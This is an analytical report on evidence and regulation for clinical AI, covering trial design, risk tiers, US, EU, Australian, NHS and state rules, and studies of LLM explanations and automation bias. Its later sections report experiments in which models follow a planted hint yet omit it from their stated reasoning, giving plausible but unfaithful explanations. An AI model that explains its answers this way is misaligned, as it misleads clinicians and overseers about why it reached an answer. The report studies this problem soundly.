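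The results of AI trials also depend heavily on which doctors take part, because most trials test a doctor and a system together. Genin and Grote found that most of seven early randomized trials had between four and eight clinicians, however many patients they enrolled. In a trial with three senior and three junior doctors, chance alone could put all the senior ones in the AI group and make the software look better than it is. Investigators can fix this by recruiting more doctors and reporting how experienced they are.

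### A chatbot has no single use

Investigators test a drug on people with particular conditions, and regulators approve it for those conditions. Doctors sometimes prescribe it for something else, but they know they are doing so. A person using a general-purpose chatbot can ask about a headache, then a child's rash, then whether to stop taking a blood thinner. A trial of the chatbot's advice on headaches would provide very little evidence about its advice on blood thinners.

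London's own conditions are therefore difficult for general-purpose chatbots to meet. A hospital that followed them would want evidence for each important use of such a chatbot and would discourage other uses, even if the chatbot had done well on some medical tasks.

Developers can narrow the task, as Doctronic did in Utah by limiting its chatbot to prescription renewals. That makes the system much more like a drug labeled for specific uses. But patients can still type anything, and someone renewing a blood-pressure drug may mention fainting in words that no tester tried, so testers have to vary what patients write as well as their medical conditions.

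### What doctors know about lithium

Doctors can't fully explain lithium's effect on mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body and that a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. They therefore check kidney function and blood levels, and warn patients that dehydration or ibuprofen can push the level too high. This knowledge lets them foresee the danger even in a patient unlike anyone in the original trials. Regulators also value such knowledge, and ask whether a claimed effect is biologically plausible.

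This is the most serious weakness in the comparison, because it affects the patients whom trials leave out. Researchers know some general facts about LLMs, such as that a change of wording can change the answer, but doctors can seldom use them to predict which patients will get bad advice. Even a partial ability to make such predictions would make trial results more useful, which is a good reason to fund interpretability research. But it doesn't justify waiting for full understanding, which medicine lacked for lithium and, before 1971, for aspirin.

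Chan objects to the comparison for a different reason. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led to the decision, and can check whether the trials included people of the patient's age. A doctor who follows a black box's recommendation doesn't know which facts it was based on. In effect, Chan compares the AI with the doctor who chooses the drug, rather than with the drug itself as London does. Chan would still allow opaque AI if the doctor can confirm its suggestion independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker, or if the patient's situation is dire and the patient has little to lose.

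Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in an AI system's training data. This works for software trained on a well-described set of mammograms, but it works badly for an LLM trained on internet text, because there is no list of patients to compare with. The doctor would have to compare the patient with those in later trials of the LLM, so those trials would need to be large and varied.

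### How much of the comparison survives

Despite these objections, London's central claim holds that strong evidence from trials can justify using something nobody fully understands. That is enough reason to reject a rule that all clinical AI must be interpretable first. But an AI system is closely comparable to a drug only when it stays fixed, does a defined job and makes errors that people notice, as in the Swedish trial. Software that drafts notes could come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since its task is narrow and doctors can spot its errors.

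A chatbot that gives patients open-ended advice is much less like a drug. Ratti and Zuchowski see the comparison with drugs mainly as a source of research strategies, and it can offer little more than that for such a chatbot. Developers can use the methods of drug trials to test the chatbot's most common and most dangerous uses one at a time, but success in those trials would not justify the untested uses.

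## The case for deciding use by use, and what regulators require

The comparison with drugs works fairly well for note-drafting software and badly for open-ended chatbots. People who hold the middle position therefore think any single threshold, whether interpretability or a randomized trial, will be too strict for some uses or too lax for others. They would demand more of a system when its errors could do more harm and when people are less likely to catch them in time.

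An example with invented numbers shows why both parts matter. Suppose note-drafting software makes a serious error in one note in 20, doctors catch nine out of ten of these errors, and one in 100 of the errors they miss harms a patient. The software then harms five patients per 100,000 notes. Suppose a triage chatbot makes a serious error in only one conversation in 200, but nobody checks its advice, and one in five of its errors harms a patient. The chatbot then harms 100 patients per 100,000 conversations, 20 times as many as the software, even though it makes a tenth as many serious errors.

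But if the doctors come to trust the drafts and catch only half the errors, the note software harms 25 patients per 100,000 notes instead of five. So anyone who wants lenient rules for a use because a clinician checks the output has to know what share of errors clinicians catch.

### Three tiers for intensive care

*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a scheme for Australian hospitals. It sorts uses by how much harm a wrong output could do, whether the resulting decision could be reversed, and how much independent judgement a clinician would need to act on the output safely.

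| Tier | Risk | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Errors are unlikely to cause direct harm and are easy to spot and undo | Drafting discharge summaries and handover notes, preparing teaching material, planning audits | A clinician reviews the output before using it, and puts no identifiable data into public platforms |
| 2 | Errors can mislead a clinician's reasoning | Interpreting guidelines, comparing classes of drug, summarizing complex cases for ward rounds | A clinician checks the output against the record or an authoritative source, and a senior clinician reviews anything that informs treatment |
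| 3 | Errors can do irreversible harm, or there is little time to correct them | Drug dosing, ventilator settings, triage, prognosis, end-of-life decisions | Only governed research or formal hospital pilots |

A note-drafting tool goes in tier 1. If the draft records the wrong knee, the doctor who examined the patient can correct it before signing. Devanand and colleagues think doctors may reasonably use such a tool without explicitly telling the patient, as long as they remain responsible for the note.

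Handover notes fit that tier less well, because errors in them are harder to spot. Devanand and colleagues put summaries for ward rounds in tier 2, and by their criteria many handover summaries belong there too. They also put any output that informs a decision about a patient's treatment in tier 2 or higher, which would move some handover notes up.

An LLM that recommends drug doses belongs in tier 3. Too much of a drug that raises blood pressure can injure an intensive-care patient before anyone has looked up the right dose. Devanand and colleagues want clinicians not to use LLMs for dosing, however busy they are and however confident the answer sounds. Asking an LLM to interpret a dosing guideline is a tier 2 use, but it becomes tier 3 when the doctor adds the patient's weight and kidney function and asks for a dose. The setting also matters, because a pharmacist on an ordinary ward may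 have time to check a dose that a doctor in intensive care has to give at once.

Devanand and colleagues do not discuss unsupervised patient chatbots, but their criteria put one that gives medical advice in tier 3. Bad advice could directly harm the woman with the sudden headache, and if she stays at home and bleeds again, nobody can reverse the decision. Acting on the advice safely would take clinical judgement that she doesn't have. A chatbot that only explained the words in her discharge letter would pose much less risk.

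The scheme is the consensus of its six authors, who call it "hypothesis-generating". They searched the literature only up to January 2025 and had no trials of LLMs in intensive care to draw on. Because the tiers depend on what an error would do, better models would not by themselves move a use to a lower tier. The scheme therefore doesn't go out of date with each new model, but a dose adviser that was almost never wrong would stay in tier 3. Devanand and colleagues want more evaluation before high-risk uses become routine, without setting a pass mark. They count poor explainability among the legal uncertainties, but they don't make interpretability or alignment a condition for any tier.

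### The National Academy's sequence

The National Academy of Medicine's *Application Readiness Cadence* (2025), a chapter of its report on generative AI, puts uses in order of readiness:

- **Near term:** educating patients, summarizing medical records and reviewing the literature.
- **Mid term:** helping to select treatments, developing treatments for rare diseases, writing notes and billing codes, and predicting the effects of genetic variants.
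- **Long term:** virtual assistants that assess symptoms and recommend how urgently someone needs care, disease surveillance, and synthetic cases for medical education.

This order broadly matches the tiers only at the top, where triage comes last. Devanand and colleagues put teaching material in their lowest tier, while the Academy puts medical education in its last group. The Academy has in mind synthetic images and cases that represent many kinds of patient. Developers need representative data to make these, so a use can be low in risk and still far from ready.

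The Academy oddly lists notes and billing codes as mid-term uses, though in the same chapter it describes ambient note-drafting as closer to deployment than virtual assistants because it is less risky. Hospitals have not followed this sequence. Many in the US were already using AI to suggest billing codes and answer patients in 2025.

*The Path Forward* (2025), another chapter of the National Academy of Medicine's report, treats the black-box problem as a reason for closer monitoring. It recommends testing each system on the local population with the local software, then monitoring it continually for errors and bias. This could catch a model that fails at one hospital because its doctors write notes differently. It would do less for a patient who uses a chatbot at home, where hospital staff don't see the result.

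### How a low-risk use becomes a high-risk one

The main objection to deciding use by use is that a tool's use doesn't stay within the category regulators assign it. Devanand and colleagues call this "tier creep". A doctor asks for a summary, then what the results might mean, then what to do about them, without noticing that the task has changed. The Academy puts patient education first and triage last, but a patient using an education chatbot to read about migraine may well ask it whether her own headache is one.

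A summary can also influence a decision without any drift. Suppose a patient arrives breathless, with a cough and a swollen calf, and the software's summary leads with the cough but omits the calf. The doctor suspects pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics. The swelling might have suggested a blood clot that had travelled to the lungs. Because the software made no recommendation, a regulator could reasonably have classed it as an administrative tool.

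Devanand and colleagues reply that clinicians should regularly ask whether they are still doing the task they began, and move to the stricter checks if not. This is sensible but hard for a tired doctor, who has to notice a gradual change while the software is making the work easier. The checks also miss omissions like the swollen calf unless the doctor reads the original record, which would use up much of the time the summary saved. Developers could help by making the software refuse questions outside its task, and evaluators could count what summaries leave out as well as what they get wrong.

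Even so, the objection gives little support to a single threshold that would require the same evidence for software that drafts routine letters as for software that prescribes. It does show that regulators should classify a summary by the decisions people base on it, which would put more summaries in tier 2.

### Explanation as a way out of US device rules

Regulators have mostly chosen the middle position too. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, but Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition in 2016. The FDA's current guidance on the exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and the law firm Covington lists the four conditions for exclusion in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The software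 must not analyse medical images or signals from devices. It must be intended to display or analyse medical information, and to support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is the closest US device law comes to requiring explanation, but software that fails it can still be used in care. Such software can count as a device, and the FDA may then ask for evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that meets all four conditions is not regulated as a device. In effect, a developer can give reasons for the software's output instead of evidence that it is safe and effective, whereas the American Medical Association wants both.

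The reasons software gives for a recommendation don't have to describe how it reached that recommendation. The FDA stresses details that matter to the decision and sources such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed papers, which an LLM could cite whether or not they had shaped its answer. The FDA believes a professional making an urgent decision may not have time to review the reasons, so software meant for urgent decisions may count as a medical device.

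The January 2026 revision loosened the rules slightly. Software may now recommend a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, although the FDA has not explained how developers should judge that. The revision is also more permissive toward software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation, if a clinician is involved and the software does not analyse the image itself. Covington notes that the guidance does not address how AI products could meet the conditions. The guidance also offers no exclusion for software that advises patients, because the third condition requires a health professional.

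### What the FDA is considering for generative devices

MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by about September 2026, none of them generative. In August, the agency published a discussion paper on how it might assess generative devices. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy.

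According to another law firm's account, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper measures risk by two factors. The first is how independently the software acts. It may inform (giving a risk score for heart disease), direct (strongly urging someone to seek emergency care), act under a professional's supervision, or act alone. The second is the harm that could result if someone relies on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even under the same level of supervision.

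The FDA is also considering whether to test chatbots over whole conversations, since a chatbot may drift from informing a patient to directing her. It asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes the advice any less directive. If a chatbot told the man with chest pain to stay at home, adding that line might not get him to hospital.

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's concern that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". This is close to the first premise of the case for waiting, but the FDA draws a different conclusion. It suggests assessing generative devices somewhat as doctors are assessed. Benchmark tests, much like board exams, would first measure a device's clinical knowledge, analytical ability, safety behaviour and communication. The developer would then confirm the device's performance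 in clinical conditions, for example in a silent trial or, for the strongest evidence, a randomized one.

This plan does not require researchers to interpret the model. Its closest equivalent to an alignment test is the testing of safety behaviour, where an evaluator could check whether a device gives in to a patient who insists that nothing is wrong. Developers of the underlying models could also give the FDA information in confidence, but they would not have to.

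The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This approach is nearly the opposite of the proposed threshold, and it would work only if monitoring caught harm quickly and the company could withdraw the device. A separate pilot, TEMPO, already lets some companies collect real-world data without prior authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

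Firm rules may be a long way off. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's new discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, which is the hardest part of any use-by-use scheme. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI developers, supports the two-part approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). At least some of the industry therefore accepts that riskier uses should face stricter rules.

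### Europe's duties, postponed to 2028

The EU's AI Act goes further towards requiring explanation. Under the Act, an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This will probably cover the vast majority of AI medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Makers of high-risk systems have duties on data quality, risk management, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale, as well as transparency and human oversight.

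Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. A hospital could probably meet both duties without knowing what happens inside the network, if the maker explained what the system was for, how often it failed and with which patients. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but only for the stand-alone uses on a separate list. That list includes emergency triage of patients, so the Act's strictest explanation requirement applies to one of the uses where people most want to wait.

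None of the high-risk duties for medical devices apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. This law postponed the duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and for stand-alone uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national enforcement bodies as the reasons. Meanwhile, makers of AI devices must still meet the EU's ordinary device rules, which require clinical evidence.

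The AI Act's duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law under which, as Hogan Lovells explains, most of the Act would no longer apply to medical devices. Parliament had backed a similar change during the negotiations over the Omnibus. Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations. The trade association MedTech Europe answered in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that the bodies that already assess devices would apply the same safeguards under device law.

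The final Omnibus left devices under the AI Act, although the Commission may now waive duties that device law already covers to the same standard. The separate reform of device law is still under way. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on it in December. If the exemption becomes law, the human-oversight duty for AI devices will depend on the reformed device rules.

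### Safety standards in Australia and the NHS

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, has no separate approval system for LLMs. A general-purpose model is not a medical device merely because someone asks it a medical question. But if a developer adapts an LLM or builds it into a product for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, the product may be a device and need evidence that it is safe and performs as intended. The regulator applies the same test to note-drafting software. A tool that only records a consultation is not a device, but one that suggests a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned may be. A developer could therefore cause tier creep through a software update that turns an unregulated tool into a regulated one.

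The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two clinical safety standards for health software, whether or not it uses AI. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or practice that installs the product. Both organisations must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe enough for its intended use. For note-drafting software, the log might include the risk that the draft omits an allergy, with the doctor's review as one of the controls. The standards don't require a trial or an explanation of each output. Their advantage is that the hospital has to consider how its own staff will use the product, which the manufacturer can't fully know.

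### Illinois forbids what Utah is trying out

Illinois has set the strictest limits on a single use of AI, psychotherapy. Its 2025 law forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but not to make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or write treatment plans that they haven't reviewed and approved. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

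The Illinois law requires a licensed professional to conduct therapy, even if an AI system has excellent trial results or is fully interpretable. It would appear to forbid a service like Limbic's, which the FDA has let into its pilot, unless a licensed professional ran it. Legislators may have good reasons to insist on a human therapist, but the ban also prevents people in Illinois who can't find one from using a system that works.

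Utah has taken the opposite approach with Doctronic's chatbot, allowing it one narrow use, renewing prescriptions, and reducing human review in stages. In the FDA's terms, the chatbot would move from acting under supervision towards acting alone. The evidence so far is how often physicians agree with the chatbot, which is a poor measure of what happens to patients afterwards. Utah would have a stronger basis for the second phase if it also tracked side effects and hospital admissions, and compared them with those of patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

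The rules differ widely in what they ask for:

| Rule, as of December 2026 | Explanation | Evidence that it works | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exclusion for decision support (in force) | Yes, to stay outside device rules | No | Yes, by a health professional |
| FDA ideas for generative devices (under discussion) | No general requirement | Benchmarks and clinical confirmation, scaled to risk | Depends on the device |
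| EU AI Act, medical devices (from August 2028) | Enough for users to interpret the output | Accuracy and robustness, with clinical evidence under device law | Yes, with the power to override |
| Australian device rules (in force) | No general requirement | Yes, if the product is a device | Depends on the device |
| NHS DCB0129 and DCB0160 (in force) | No | A safety case | Of the system, but not of every output |
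| Illinois therapy law (in force) | No | No | Yes, by a licensed professional |
| Utah renewal pilot (under way) | No | Agreement with physicians | Every case at first, then a sample |

None of them requires anyone to interpret a model's internal activity or to show that the model is aligned.

### The chatbots that device rules miss

Medical device rules usually depend on the purpose a company claims for its product. A small company that sells a symptom checker may need FDA authorization, while a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same questions may not. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's authority. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that these chatbots were one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of the patients' organization Generation Patient wants more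 oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

So the use that belongs in the highest tier often gets the least scrutiny, which is a reason to doubt that the proposed threshold would protect the patients who most need it. If regulators approved only interpretable medical devices, hospitals would lose many supervised tools, and the man with chest pain could still ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to stay at home. To protect him, legislators would first have to regulate chatbots according to how people can be expected to use them.

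## Do explanations help people catch the model's errors?

Rules that ask for explanations are usually based on the assumption that people who see a system's reasons will be better at spotting its mistakes. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubted this and argued that existing methods were unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more transparent or less biased. They wanted developers to test models rigorously on both their own and outside data instead, and they cautioned against requiring explainability.

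They wrote before ChatGPT, mainly about the kind of add-on explanation that Babic and colleagues also criticized. LLMs write their explanations in ordinary language, so the argument needs testing again. An LLM's explanation could fail because it doesn't reflect what produced the answer, or because clinicians accept wrong answers even after reading it.

### Hiding the clues a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers depended on the reasons they gave. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and three models that now have successors (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time in the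 question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the step as causal.

They summarized the results as causal density, which is the share of a model's steps that are causal, worked out for each question and then averaged over all the questions:

$$\text{causal density} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{T_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *T<sub>i</sub>* is the number of steps the model gave for question *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the number of those steps that were causal. In an invented example, a model answers three questions. One of its four steps is causal on the first question, none of five on the second, and one of two on the third. The shares are 0.25, 0 and 0.5, and their average, the causal density, is 0.25. The real figures were 0.10 for ChatGPT-5, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude, so about nine steps in ten made no difference on their own.

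Even so, that nine-tenths of the reasoning may still have influenced the model's answers, because a question can contain other evidence for the same conclusion. One question described a baby boy with repeated infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disorder. The model's first step quoted the words "recurrent bacterial infections". The investigators hid those words, but the question's next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. Similarly, a doctor who diagnosed a heart attack from chest pain, sweating and an abnormal heart tracing might well reach the same diagnosis with any one of them hidden, even though all three were real reasons for her diagnosis.

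*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes the same criticism, that hiding one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found in another step. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their method gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

They also report that hiding steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, and they take this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. But they are comparing percentages of very different totals. Hiding a step corrected ChatGPT-5's answer 31% of the time on the eight questions it had got wrong, and spoiled it 5% of the time on the 92 it had got right. Over all 100 questions, average accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

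### The hint that explanations left out

Another of their experiments gives much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. The investigators added a line to each question saying that one wrong option was correct. Without this hint, the models got 87% to 91% of the questions right. With it, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Most of the hinted answers would have been different without the hint, so an explanation that cited only the patient's symptoms left out the main cause of the answer.

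Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint 51% of the time, but Claude followed the hint just as often whether or not they mentioned it. The mentions would still help a reader see where the answer had come from.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, because nobody writes "the correct answer is B" in a medical record and developers train models to follow instructions. Its automatic search for phrases about the hint may also have missed subtle mentions. But a doctor who writes "probable migraine" in a referral letter could influence a model in a similar way. If the model then gave migraine as its diagnosis and listed only the symptoms that fit, the specialist might mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

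One kind of misleading prompt, however, had little effect on the models. The investigators showed them three example questions where the second option was always correct, then asked a question where a different option was correct. The models chose the second option in only 1% or 2% of cases. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues had found that older models were susceptible to this kind of bias, so findings about faithfulness may not carry over from one generation of models to the next.

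### Why correct answers looked less faithful

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), published in September, reports a similar test with 150 questions from the same collection. The six models were GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B, OpenBioLLM-8B, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. More surprisingly, it changed incorrect answers more often (39.8%) than correct ones (21.2%).

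Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. A less worrying explanation is that an easy question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model can still reach it if one is missing. On a hard question, a model may be almost equally likely to choose either of two options, so a small change can switch its answer. This explanation also fits the other results. The scores were lower on questions that most of the models got right, and lower when a model kept giving the same answer to a repeated question.

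Some answers may also have changed by chance. OpenBioLLM-8B was consistent in only 73% of repeated runs, even when nobody had altered the question.

Investigators could learn more by removing all the cited clues at once. If the answer still didn't change, the model must have relied on something else, such as a detail it hadn't cited or its memory of a published exam question. Until someone does this, regulators should not set a pass mark based on such scores, because doing so could favour models that are less sure of their answers.

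Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The warning is sensible, but the 8.8% figure is weak support for it. The concepts a single model cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% between runs, so much of the mismatch may come from different words for the same finding.

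These experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs and do not examine its internal activity. They also use exam questions, and Jiang and colleagues found no equivalent test of free-text answers about a patient's full record, the setting in which clinicians would read the explanations. So there is good evidence that explanations can leave out important influences on a model's answer, but no reliable estimate of how often they do so in practice.

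### Clinicians who saw the fault and still followed the model

A faithful explanation protects patients only if someone notices the error it reveals. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with older, non-generative software that read chest X-rays. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure.

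The clinicians saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the model was deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
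| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians worse off than with no AI.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the information they needed to distrust the model, but most of the damage still occurred.

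Other studies of medical images have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and to 88.5% when the software also highlighted what had influenced it, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, cite a more favourable study by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with such highlighting than with the AI's output alone, and better at overruling the AI when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts' explanations can also be biased or cause overconfidence, yet doctors rely on them. This is a fair reason to offer explanations, but the evidence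 is too inconsistent to justify requiring them as a safeguard.

### Automation bias when the adviser is an LLM

Explanations have to overcome automation bias, which can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience helped but did not eliminate the bias. A real product would probably make fewer errors, but radiologists might then be less watchful.

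*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of ChatGPT-4o in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could ignore the model's recommendations. For half the physicians, the investigators planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14.0 points after adjustment. The score covers all six cases, so the gap was probably larger on the three with errors.

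The finding is not unusual. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed research on AI advice in general and found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

Clinicians may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in actual care. The investigators compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't, and found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. We can't tell from this how they would have responded to a serious error, because the investigators did not separate out the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

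### Reasons that make people agree

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence in favour of LLM explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One randomly assigned group worked alone. The others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

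In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning mainly made them more likely to accept correct diagnoses, so this comparison doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

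The list of five diagnoses did worse. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists still chose it in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

Two other experiments also measured acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examines advice from AI that combines several kinds of data. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the US law school admission test.

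| Source | Accepted correct advice, without → with explanation | Rejected or corrected wrong advice, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | 81–90% → 91–94% | 69–75% → 70% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice in all three, but helped them catch errors only on the law school test, where they still missed more than half. That test may differ because a logic question contains everything needed to check the argument. Readers of a medical case may need information that isn't there, and may not know enough to notice that it is missing.

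People may also respond to the presence of an explanation more than to its content. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations, but they cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people reported about as much trust when given empty explanations as when given real ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

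Anyone who wants explanations for safety should therefore measure whether they help people reject wrong advice. Overall accuracy can be high even if the explanations don't help with this, because most of the advice in these studies is correct.

Warnings may help people catch a model's errors more than explanations do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings from three different LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light showed them which recommendations to check more carefully, but not why. It could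 fail if the three LLMs made the same mistake, and the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark information.

Hatherley and colleagues also mention the option of making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This would probably keep them thinking for themselves, but it would also take some of the time the software was meant to save.

### Sources a clinician can open

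Mesinovic and colleagues accept that an LLM's account of its own reasoning is often unreliable, and propose several improvements. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents such as clinical guidelines, and the model writes an answer based on the passages it finds, with citations. The doctor can then check whether the cited guideline supports the advice.

Mesinovic and colleagues also propose tree-of-thoughts and graph-of-thoughts, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning that software can display as branches or a network. They believe these methods can reveal a model's internal reasoning. But the branches are still text that the model has generated, so they could be as unfaithful as a single chain of thought. They also suggest measuring faithfulness by checking whether a model's reasons for choosing a blood-pressure drug match official guidelines.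 That would measure whether the reasons are medically sound, which is probably more useful to a doctor, but not whether they produced the recommendation.

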